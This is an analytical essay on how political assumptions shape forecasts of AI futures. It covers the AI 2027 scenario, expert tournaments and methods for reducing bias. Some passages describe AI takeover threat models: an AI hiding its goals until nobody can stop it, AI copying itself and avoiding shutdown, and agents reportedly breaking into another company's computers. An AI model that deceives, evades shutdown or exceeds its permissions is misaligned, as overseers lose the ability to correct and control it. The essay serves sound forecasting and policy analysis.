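Some experts expect AI to give one state control over the rest, some expect it to escape human control, and others expect it only to replace human labour. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, call these positions the dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines. The dominance and extinction doctrines share most of their technical premises, including rapid progress once AI can do AI research. They differ on whether the people who build a superintelligence could control it. The main question is who builds it first if they could, but there is no point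 in winning the race if they couldn't.

The dominance doctrine relies heavily on a political assumption. Some of its supporters hope that a group of democracies led by the United States will stay ahead and then press other countries to give up the technology. Amadori and colleagues point out that a democracy that won the race might not remain one, because whoever controlled the superintelligence could ignore courts and voters. They work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI safety company, so they are not neutral. They also say that the doctrines overlap and that many experts hedge between them.

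*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction and wants international control of AI. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wants markets to develop technology as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants communities harmed by existing AI systems to be able to refuse them. Oldenburg and Papyshev find libertarian ideas in Andreessen's text and a left-wing concern with redistributing power in DAIR's.

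The study covers only one text from each camp and leaves the political views of each camp's members for later research. MIRI shows why that research is needed. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also founded LessWrong, which has many libertarian readers, so anyone who guessed the politics of MIRI's supporters from its call for global regulation might get them wrong.

Scholars can also disagree about which side of the debate a person is on. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. They also suggest that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk into American policymaking. Oldenburg and Papyshev instead chose Andreessen to represent the people who reject fears of existential risk, which fits his manifesto better.

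In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), Inoue applies to AI scenarios Aristotle's classification of governments by how many people rule and whether they rule for everyone's benefit or their own. A singleton is rule by one, which becomes a monarchy under a philosopher king if the AI shares human values and a tyranny if it doesn't. A multipolar scenario is rule by a few, and Inoue expects it to become a selfish oligarchy because competition makes it hard for the rulers to be generous. Inoue prefers an "ecosystem" in which many AI systems, people and companies depend on one another.

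The expectation about oligarchy relies on a belief about competition, though it looks like a conclusion about AI. Andreessen's manifesto describes markets as the way "we take care of people we don't know". Someone who agreed with him could accept Inoue's description of several competing powers and still expect them to serve the public well. How well they did so would depend more on whether they needed anything from the public than on how many of them there were. The ecosystem scenario looks favourable largely because Inoue defines it as a network whose members need one another.

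### Why detail persuades

People often find a story more believable when it contains more detail, although each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. For example, a scenario might claim that the United States will refuse a treaty with China in 2027 because company leaders tell the president that America is winning. That can't be more probable than the simpler claim that the United States will refuse, which would be true whatever the reason. But the motive makes the refusal easier to imagine.

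Suppose a takeover story has five steps:

1. AI learns to do AI research by itself.
2. Training leaves it with goals of its own.
3. The government lets the leading company continue.
4. The rival states fail to agree on a pause.
5. The AI hides its goals until nobody can stop it.

If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step convincing might expect the probability to be much higher.

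Steps 3 and 4 are about institutions. Someone who trusts governments more might give each step a 60% probability, which lowers the probability of the whole scenario to about 18%. Someone more cynical might give each 95%, which raises it to about 46%. The second person thinks the scenario is two and a half times as likely as the first does, even though they agree completely about the technology.

The 33% is the probability of only one route to an AI takeover, though, and AI could take over by others. If a takeover would still happen in 30% of the cases where this scenario didn't, the total probability of a takeover would be about 53%. So the danger is still worth taking seriously even though *AI 2027* is too specific to come true in every detail. *AI 2027* doesn't claim that it will, and describes much of the scenario as guesswork.

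The same arithmetic applies to the view of AI as normal technology. It requires AI to spread slowly, regulators to act in time, ordinary safety methods to work and military competition not to disrupt the other three. If these conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. Because Narayanan and Kapoor don't tell a story, readers may treat their view as what happens if nothing unusual occurs, rather than as a forecast that depends on several conditions. A detailed scenario makes its assumptions easier to find and dispute.

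### What grading the predictions can test

*AI 2027* contains many early predictions that anyone can check. It forecast, for example, that AI agents would score 65% on a test of basic computer tasks by mid-2025 and 80% by early 2026, and that annual spending on data centres would reach $400 billion. If such predictions prove accurate, that would be a reason to trust the team's judgement about how fast AI improves and how much companies invest, but little reason to trust its judgement about whether a president would turn down a treaty two years later.

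A few early predictions do concern institutions. In the scenario, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington later that year. Graders can check both predictions. They can't yet check the committee's vote or the failed treaty, because those events depend on AI systems more advanced than any in the scenario's early chapters. Even then, if a real committee chose to slow down, nobody could observe what would have happened if it had raced instead.

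Trump's refusal in September 2026 to slow AI progress resembles the scenario in *AI 2027*. But in the scenario, the companies that want regulation to slow the leader have fallen behind, whereas this time several leading companies backed slower progress. Their support is weak evidence either way, since a company risks little by backing a slowdown that the government has refused to organise.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI proves meaningfully better at either task, that would cast doubt on their account of human abilities. But regulators could still fail to make companies follow the rules even if the prediction holds.

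### Swapping the actors

Readers can check a scenario for political assumptions before events play out. They can swap two of its political actors, keep the technology the same, and see which conclusions change. A change is suspicious if the scenario gives no reason for it.

In this version of *AI 2027*, a Chinese company has the computing power that OpenBrain had and leads the American company by two months.

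| Original scenario | After the swap | Reason in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The leading AI has goals of its own | No change | Both sides train AI in similar ways |
| China steals the leader's model | The US steals it | The side that is behind has more to gain |
| China wants a treaty and the US refuses | The US wants one and China refuses | The side that is behind fears losing |
| A leak to the press causes public outrage before the vote | Probably no leak or public vote | None given for China |
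| The leading developer is a private company | Unclear | China centralises partly because it lacks chips, which no longer applies |
| A mostly American committee controls an obedient superintelligence | A Chinese committee controls it | None for calling either version more hopeful |

The theft and the treaty pass the test of swapping the countries because the scenario explains them by which country is ahead. A reader who can easily imagine China stealing a model but not the United States doing so has found one of their own assumptions. The missing leak reflects a real difference between the countries, since journalists have much less freedom in China, but the scenario doesn't give that reason. Nor does this difference obviously make a Chinese lead more dangerous. In the original story, Chinese safety researchers frighten the country's leader into seeking a pause, and he might be able to stop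 a project without persuading a committee of ten.

The last row tests a value judgement instead of a forecast. Many American readers would find the ending less hopeful if Chinese officials were in charge, and they could give reasons, such as China's lack of competitive elections. But American elections offer less reassurance than they seem to, because a committee with a superintelligence could escape voters' control in the United States too.

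Swapping the two states in a scenario can't expose an assumption that applies equally to both. In *AI 2027*, both governments race, and they still race after the swap. The team may have been too quick to assume that great powers behave this way. To see how much of the scenario depends on that assumption, readers would have to change the behaviour directly.

The darker ending of *AI 2027* would change little if the developer were public instead of private. A government laboratory that used the same training methods would produce an AI with the same hidden goals, and the laboratory would still press ahead for fear of China. Competition between American companies would matter less, but it doesn't drive the decision to continue.

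The same change, from a private developer to a public one, matters much more to Narayanan and Kapoor's account. In their examples, a company behaves safely because a regulator can take away its licence, a court can make it pay damages or its customers can leave. A government laboratory cannot lose customers to competitors, and the state would be punishing itself if it imposed penalties. Their reasons for expecting people to stay in control of AI are therefore much weaker for a public developer, and their analysis does not cover military laboratories.

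## What can forecasters do to reduce political bias?

Several methods narrow the gap between political groups' answers, but researchers have mostly tested them on questions whose answers they already knew or would soon learn. A forecast of AI takeover by 2100 is harder to improve, because nobody can reward or correct the forecaster in time. The most useful methods for such a forecast break it into parts that people can check sooner, or show which parts depend on the forecaster's politics.

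### Paying for correct answers

Some people give the answer that makes their party look good because they lose nothing by being wrong. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* by paying Americans for correct answers to factual questions, such as how unemployment had changed under George W. Bush. Small payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%.

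Paying for "don't know" answers helps because a person who has no idea can otherwise support their party without losing money. Suppose a correct answer to a yes-or-no question earns $1. Someone who is guessing expects to earn 50 cents from either answer, so they may as well choose the one that favors their party. If "don't know" earns 60 cents, guessing in their party's favor costs them 10 cents on average.

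Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) found in *You Cannot Be Serious* that paying people for correct answers reduced partisan differences in what they said about the economy, as did showing them an on-screen message that asked for accurate answers.

Paying experts for accuracy can't work directly for a question about extinction by 2100. Few of today's experts will be alive to collect, and nobody will be if humanity is extinct, so an expert who cared only about the money would say that extinction won't happen, whatever they believed. Any survey of AI experts could still ask them to be accurate, because that doesn't require knowing the outcome. But requests and payments mainly affect people who knowingly give less accurate answers than they could, and someone who has sincerely misread the evidence will give the same answer with or without them.

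### Scored tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for many events and the organisers grade them once the outcomes are known. The grading has to reward honesty, which is what a proper scoring rule does. One such rule is the squared error used earlier to compare experts on the left and right, where a lower score is better. Here are the expected scores of someone who believes an event has a 20% chance:

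- If they say 20%: 0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16
- If they say 50%: 0.2 × (1 − 0.5)² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.25

Any answer other than 20% would also have a worse expected score, so a forecaster who exaggerates to help a political cause will score worse on average.

Tournaments may also change people's politics. In *Forecasting Tournaments, Epistemic Humility and Attitude Depolarization*, Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes (2019) reported that participants' own political attitudes became more moderate, as did the attitudes they attributed to the other side. Tetlock's political experts explained away their mistakes after Gorbachev's reforms, which is harder to do when forecasts are numerical and graded. More moderate attitudes don't guarantee more accurate forecasts, though.

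For questions about the distant future, organisers can grade only the near-term forecasts and hope that people who do well on those also judge the distant ones better. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, described below, made it possible to test this, and the results were discouraging.

### Exchanging estimates in groups

People can also improve their estimates by seeing other people's, even in a group whose members all support the same party. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) reports two online experiments on whether members of such groups reinforce one another's bias. Groups made up only of Democrats or only of Republicans answered factual questions on which the parties tend to differ. Participants saw their peers' estimates and could then revise their own. Both parties' groups became more accurate, and the gap between the parties shrank.

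This can happen if the people furthest from the truth revise their answers most, because the group average then moves towards the answers of the better-informed members.

Discussion can also make groups more extreme. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together small groups of liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and of conservatives from Colorado Springs. After they discussed topics such as a climate treaty and affirmative action, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. These groups argued face to face about what should be done, whereas Becker and colleagues' participants exchanged numerical estimates on factual questions.

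Reminders of political party can also hinder learning. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) asked people to forecast the trend in a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice. Liberals and conservatives who exchanged estimates in mixed groups became more accurate, and the difference between them disappeared. Participants learned less from one another when the researchers displayed party logos or told them about their peers' politics.

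An organiser could apply this to AI by having experts exchange anonymous probabilities before they discuss policy. The exchange is less likely to produce accurate forecasts about AI than about sea ice. Somebody in a sea-ice group may have read the graph correctly, but nobody knows which AI experts are closest to the truth about 2100. The group will move towards its most stubborn members even if they are only the most confident, not the most accurate.

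### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute combined scoring with discussion in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

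The discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%.

Some participants blamed the format. One commented on the blog Astral Codex Ten that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion. Another thought most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. A third reader saw little sign of party loyalty in the AI debate so far, but doubted this would last. These are a few people's impressions, but they gave the organisers good reason to try a more intensive format.

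By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

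Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. People's accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. We therefore can't use accuracy up to 2025 to decide whose estimate of extinction risk by 2100 to trust, though the superforecasters' errors about AI do weaken any of their arguments that relied on slow progress.

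Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over relying on individuals, which would lift an average forecaster above roughly five-sixths of the others. A median also stops a few partisans with extreme estimates from moving the result far, but it can't correct a lean that most of the panel shares.

### Looking for evidence that would change minds

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree agree in advance on what evidence should change each person's view. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It had 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the earlier tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers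 expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued on a private forum and met opponents in video calls, most of them moderated. In each call, the two had to summarise each other's views and then look for *cruxes*. In this project, a crux was a question that would usually have an answer by 2030 and would change someone's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

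The estimates hardly converged. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics said.

Each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side stated them, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. Both groups put the chance of AI outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed more about the timing and extent of change. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar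 chances of AI causing extinction, halving the population or making life very bad within the next thousand years, with the concerned at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

Participants suggested about 250 cruxes. The table shows how four of them would change the median estimate in each group.

| Question, with a 2030 deadline | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no |
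|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off? | 25% | 23% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 28% | 17% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 40% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

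The question about evaluators narrowed the gap between the groups the most, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30 + 0.78 × 19, or a little under 22 points, which is only about one point less than the original gap.

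Each group would learn most from hearing that people like themselves had changed their minds. The researchers think this is probably because participants would assume that people they trust had seen good evidence. That assumption is reasonable, but it could also pass on political bias. If a group's trusted experts mostly share its politics, its members could wait years for those experts to change their minds, even though they are unlikely to. Blake complained that the concerned participants spent too much time "in silos that lack ideological diversity".

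One proposed crux was whether, by 2030, one party's supporters would be at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority for the president and Congress. Both groups put the chance at 20%. The median participant in each group said the answer would not change their estimate at all. Some concerned participants did think it mattered, since their group's median estimate was 30% if AI became that partisan and 17% if it didn't. A partisan fight could make it harder for Congress to act, which would be a sound reason to raise an estimate.

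The project can't show whether this kind of exchange reduces political bias. The researchers grouped people by their estimates, not their politics, and 22 people would have been too few to compare by politics. It does show that weeks of careful argument may leave a disagreement almost unchanged even when both sides understand it. Much of the remaining disagreement was about which kinds of reasoning to trust. Sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments and thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

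### What has happened to the cruxes

Nearly all the cruxes have deadlines around 2030, so the main test is still to come. One crux that may be resolved soon is whether AI will forecast more accurately than the median of a team of ten superforecasters. The concerned gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged that the best humans were still ahead but expected AI to draw level in about six months. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, is more cautious. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that a February 2026 summary had made superforecasters sound more confident of AI's success than they were. The result wouldn't change either group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe much. The median concerned estimate was 26% if AI forecast more accurately and 21% if it didn't, and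 the median sceptical estimates were 0.2% and 0.1% respectively.

Answers can also be hard to judge. Another crux was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it sought power, for example by hacking. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, which sounds like this behaviour, but the judges would have to decide whether OpenAI's response amounted to trying to disable the system. A sceptic might also accept that the answer was technically yes and see nothing alarming in it, a problem Rosenberg and colleagues expected.

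### Conditional trees

A conditional tree arranges cruxes in order. Forecasters estimate the chance of an early event, then the chance of the next event both if the first happens and if it doesn't, and so on up to the distant outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute has used AI experts' forecasts to look for the most informative branches about AI risk.

In a single-branch example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and finds an event with a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would be 6.2% if the event happened and 29.7% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. By the researchers' measure, learning whether the event happened would remove only about 5% of the participant's uncertainty, but this was typical for a concerned participant's best question.

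Breaking a forecast into a tree of smaller questions helps with political bias because it separates claims about machines from claims about governments. Two experts may find that they agree on every branch except whether Congress will act. A tree also lets forecasters score part of a distant forecast early, since the first branches may have answers within a few years.

The later branches remain untested, and people may not know how they would react to events. Concerned participants seldom expected new AI policies to change their estimates, but some lowered their estimates during the project because of such policies. The researchers also asked twice how likely a catastrophe would be if two AI disasters occurred, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. The median concerned participant's estimate was 37% with about ten minutes to think and 17% with about an hour.

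### Grading people on what others will say

Reciprocal scoring grades forecasters on how well they predict another group's answers, which avoids the wait until 2100. If two groups of good forecasters each predict the other's median and can't communicate, their best strategy may be to work out the truth and assume the other group will too. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* on questions that would soon have answers. Forecasters graded this way were about as accurate as those graded on what happened.

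Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecast, so it discourages honest answers when they know that group is biased. Suppose an expert believes the chance of AI takeover is 10% but expects the other group to say 2%. The expert can expect the best score by saying 2%. If the other group leans to one side politically, the scoring rewards everyone for copying that lean. Organisers could reduce this problem by having forecasters predict the answers of a politically mixed group, but this wouldn't remove an error that both sides share.

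Organisers also need to keep predictions of what a panel will say separate from people's own beliefs. A reader could easily mistake such a prediction for the panel's view of what will happen. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which describes its panel of AI experts, the institute revised its report after a critic found an error related to a question of this kind.

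The method can help with political bias even when nobody is paid. If liberals and conservatives predict each other's estimates and then compare their predictions with the actual estimates, they can see whether they have exaggerated their disagreement.

### What surveys of experts should record

Survey teams could find out whether politics affects forecasts by asking respondents about their political views. They should ask about economic views and attitudes to authority as well as party. These questions are best asked after the forecasts, so that they don't prompt respondents to forecast as partisans. The team should store the answers separately from names and publish results only for groups large enough to hide individuals, since a group of four conservatives, for example, would have little anonymity.

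Forecasters also need to ask separate questions about how likely a scenario is, how bad it would be and what policy should follow. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against a risk. In the method it draws on, an expert might assign 10% to evidence for an AI takeover and 60% to evidence against it, leaving 30% undecided. The chance of a takeover would then lie between 10% and 40%. Another expert might assign 10% and 90%, leaving nothing undecided. Both might answer "10%" if a survey asked only for a probability, but political beliefs could influence the first expert's answer much more.

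Teams can then report results by political outlook and reweight them, counting some groups' answers more heavily to see how much the overall estimate changes. Suppose a panel has 190 left-leaning experts with an average estimate of 7.6% and 10 right-leaning experts with an average of 3.6%. The calculation below averages log-odds and assumes the same spread of opinion within each group as in the earlier example of a politically skewed panel.

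| Weighting | Estimate | Range that allows for chance |
|---|---|---|
| As surveyed | 7.3% | 5.6–9.4% |
| Each side counts for half | 5.2% | 2.8–9.4% |

Reweighting the panel for political balance lowers the estimate by about two points but nearly doubles the width of the range, because half the result now depends on ten conservatives, and one unusual answer among them could move it noticeably. Reweighting is useful for checking how sensitive the result is to the panel's politics, but the balanced figure shouldn't replace the original. Readers can worry less about the panel's politics if the two figures are close. If they are far apart, the team needs to recruit more people from the smaller group before it can conclude much.

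An equal political split isn't obviously the right target either. If the aim is to learn what AI researchers think, the weights should match the field's political mix, which nobody knows well. Recruiting people for their politics could also bring in some who know less about AI, and their errors might outweigh any bias they corrected.

A more serious objection is that publishing the results could politicise the field. Readers who saw a headline such as "Liberal experts fear AI twice as much as conservative ones" would learn which view belongs to their side, even if the difference explained almost none of the variance. Experts would read it too, and the sea-ice experiment suggests that they might then learn less from colleagues with different politics. But politicians already accuse AI companies and researchers of political motives, and if the results are withheld, nobody can show whether those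 politicians are wrong. A reasonable compromise is to publish the correlation and the reweighted estimate together, say how much of the disagreement politics leaves unexplained, and avoid ranking the two sides.

### One forecast, step by step

A single forecaster can use most of these methods without a tournament or a survey team. Suppose Maria wants to estimate the chance of a multipolar scenario. She can proceed as follows.

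**1. Forecasters can write questions that an opponent would accept.** An opponent could object to "Will power over AI be healthily distributed?" because "healthily" is a value judgement. Maria instead asks whether, on 1 January 2040, at least three separately controlled developers will have AI systems no more than six months behind the best, with no company, government or AI system able to dominate the rest. She also names judges who could settle borderline cases.

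**2. Forecasters can write down a first estimate and, separately, their preferences.** Maria's first estimate is 70%. She also notes that she would like this outcome, because she fears any single authority over AI, and that she opposes nationalising AI companies. If her estimate later turns out to be too high, she will know to check first whether these views influenced it.

**3. Divide the forecast into conditions.** *Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast debates on AI risk, sorts people's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. This helps because a moral premise has no place in an estimate of likelihood. Maria has three conditions and estimates each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

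| Condition | Maria's estimate | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The leader stays less than six months ahead | 70% | Mainly technical |
| No government brings the leading developers under one authority | 80% | Institutional |
| The rival AI systems don't combine into a single power | 90% | Both |

Multiplying these gives about 50%. Maria thinks a multipolar outcome still has a 20% chance if the first condition fails, because the leader might pull further ahead for a while and then lose its advantage. This adds 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percentage points, for a total of 56%, well below her first estimate of 70%. She can't think of another route that would make up the difference, so she concludes that her first estimate partly reflected what she hoped would happen.

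**4. Test the political conditions.** Maria swaps the political actors, as readers can do with *AI 2027*. She supports the president's party, and realises she would have put the second condition at 60% under a president from the other party. She has no evidence for the difference, and either party could govern for much of the time before 2040. She settles on 70%, which brings the total down to 50%.

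**5. Forecasters can predict an opponent's answer, then ask for it.** Maria expects David, who favours public control of AI, to put the second condition at 30%. He says 50% and agrees with her other figures. His numbers give a total of about 38%, so their disagreement about governments changes the total by 12 or 13 points, and they don't disagree about the technology.

Maria also asks David what she has left out. He doubts the third condition, because rival AI systems might strike a bargain, as they do in the AI Futures Project's scenarios. Maria could reply with an argument that a concerned participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' project attributed to the sceptics. If many AI systems have similar abilities and different interests, they may have reason to uphold existing institutions and stop any one system from seizing power. Neither argument settles the matter, so David keeps his 90% but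 marks it as the figure he trusts least.

**6. Find a crux with an early deadline.** They agree to ask whether the US government will take operating control of a leading AI developer by the end of 2028. Maria gives this a 10% chance. If it happens, she would lower her probability for the second condition to 25%, and if it doesn't, she would raise it to 75%. These figures are consistent with her current estimate of 70%, because 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 75 = 70. If her other figures stay the same, her probability of a multipolar scenario would be about 22% after a government takeover and 53% without one.

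**7. Forecasters can record everything and return to it.** At the end of 2028, Maria scores her 10% forecast and compares her new estimate with the one she promised. If the government has taken control and she still says 50%, she has to explain what she learned in the meantime that would have persuaded David too.
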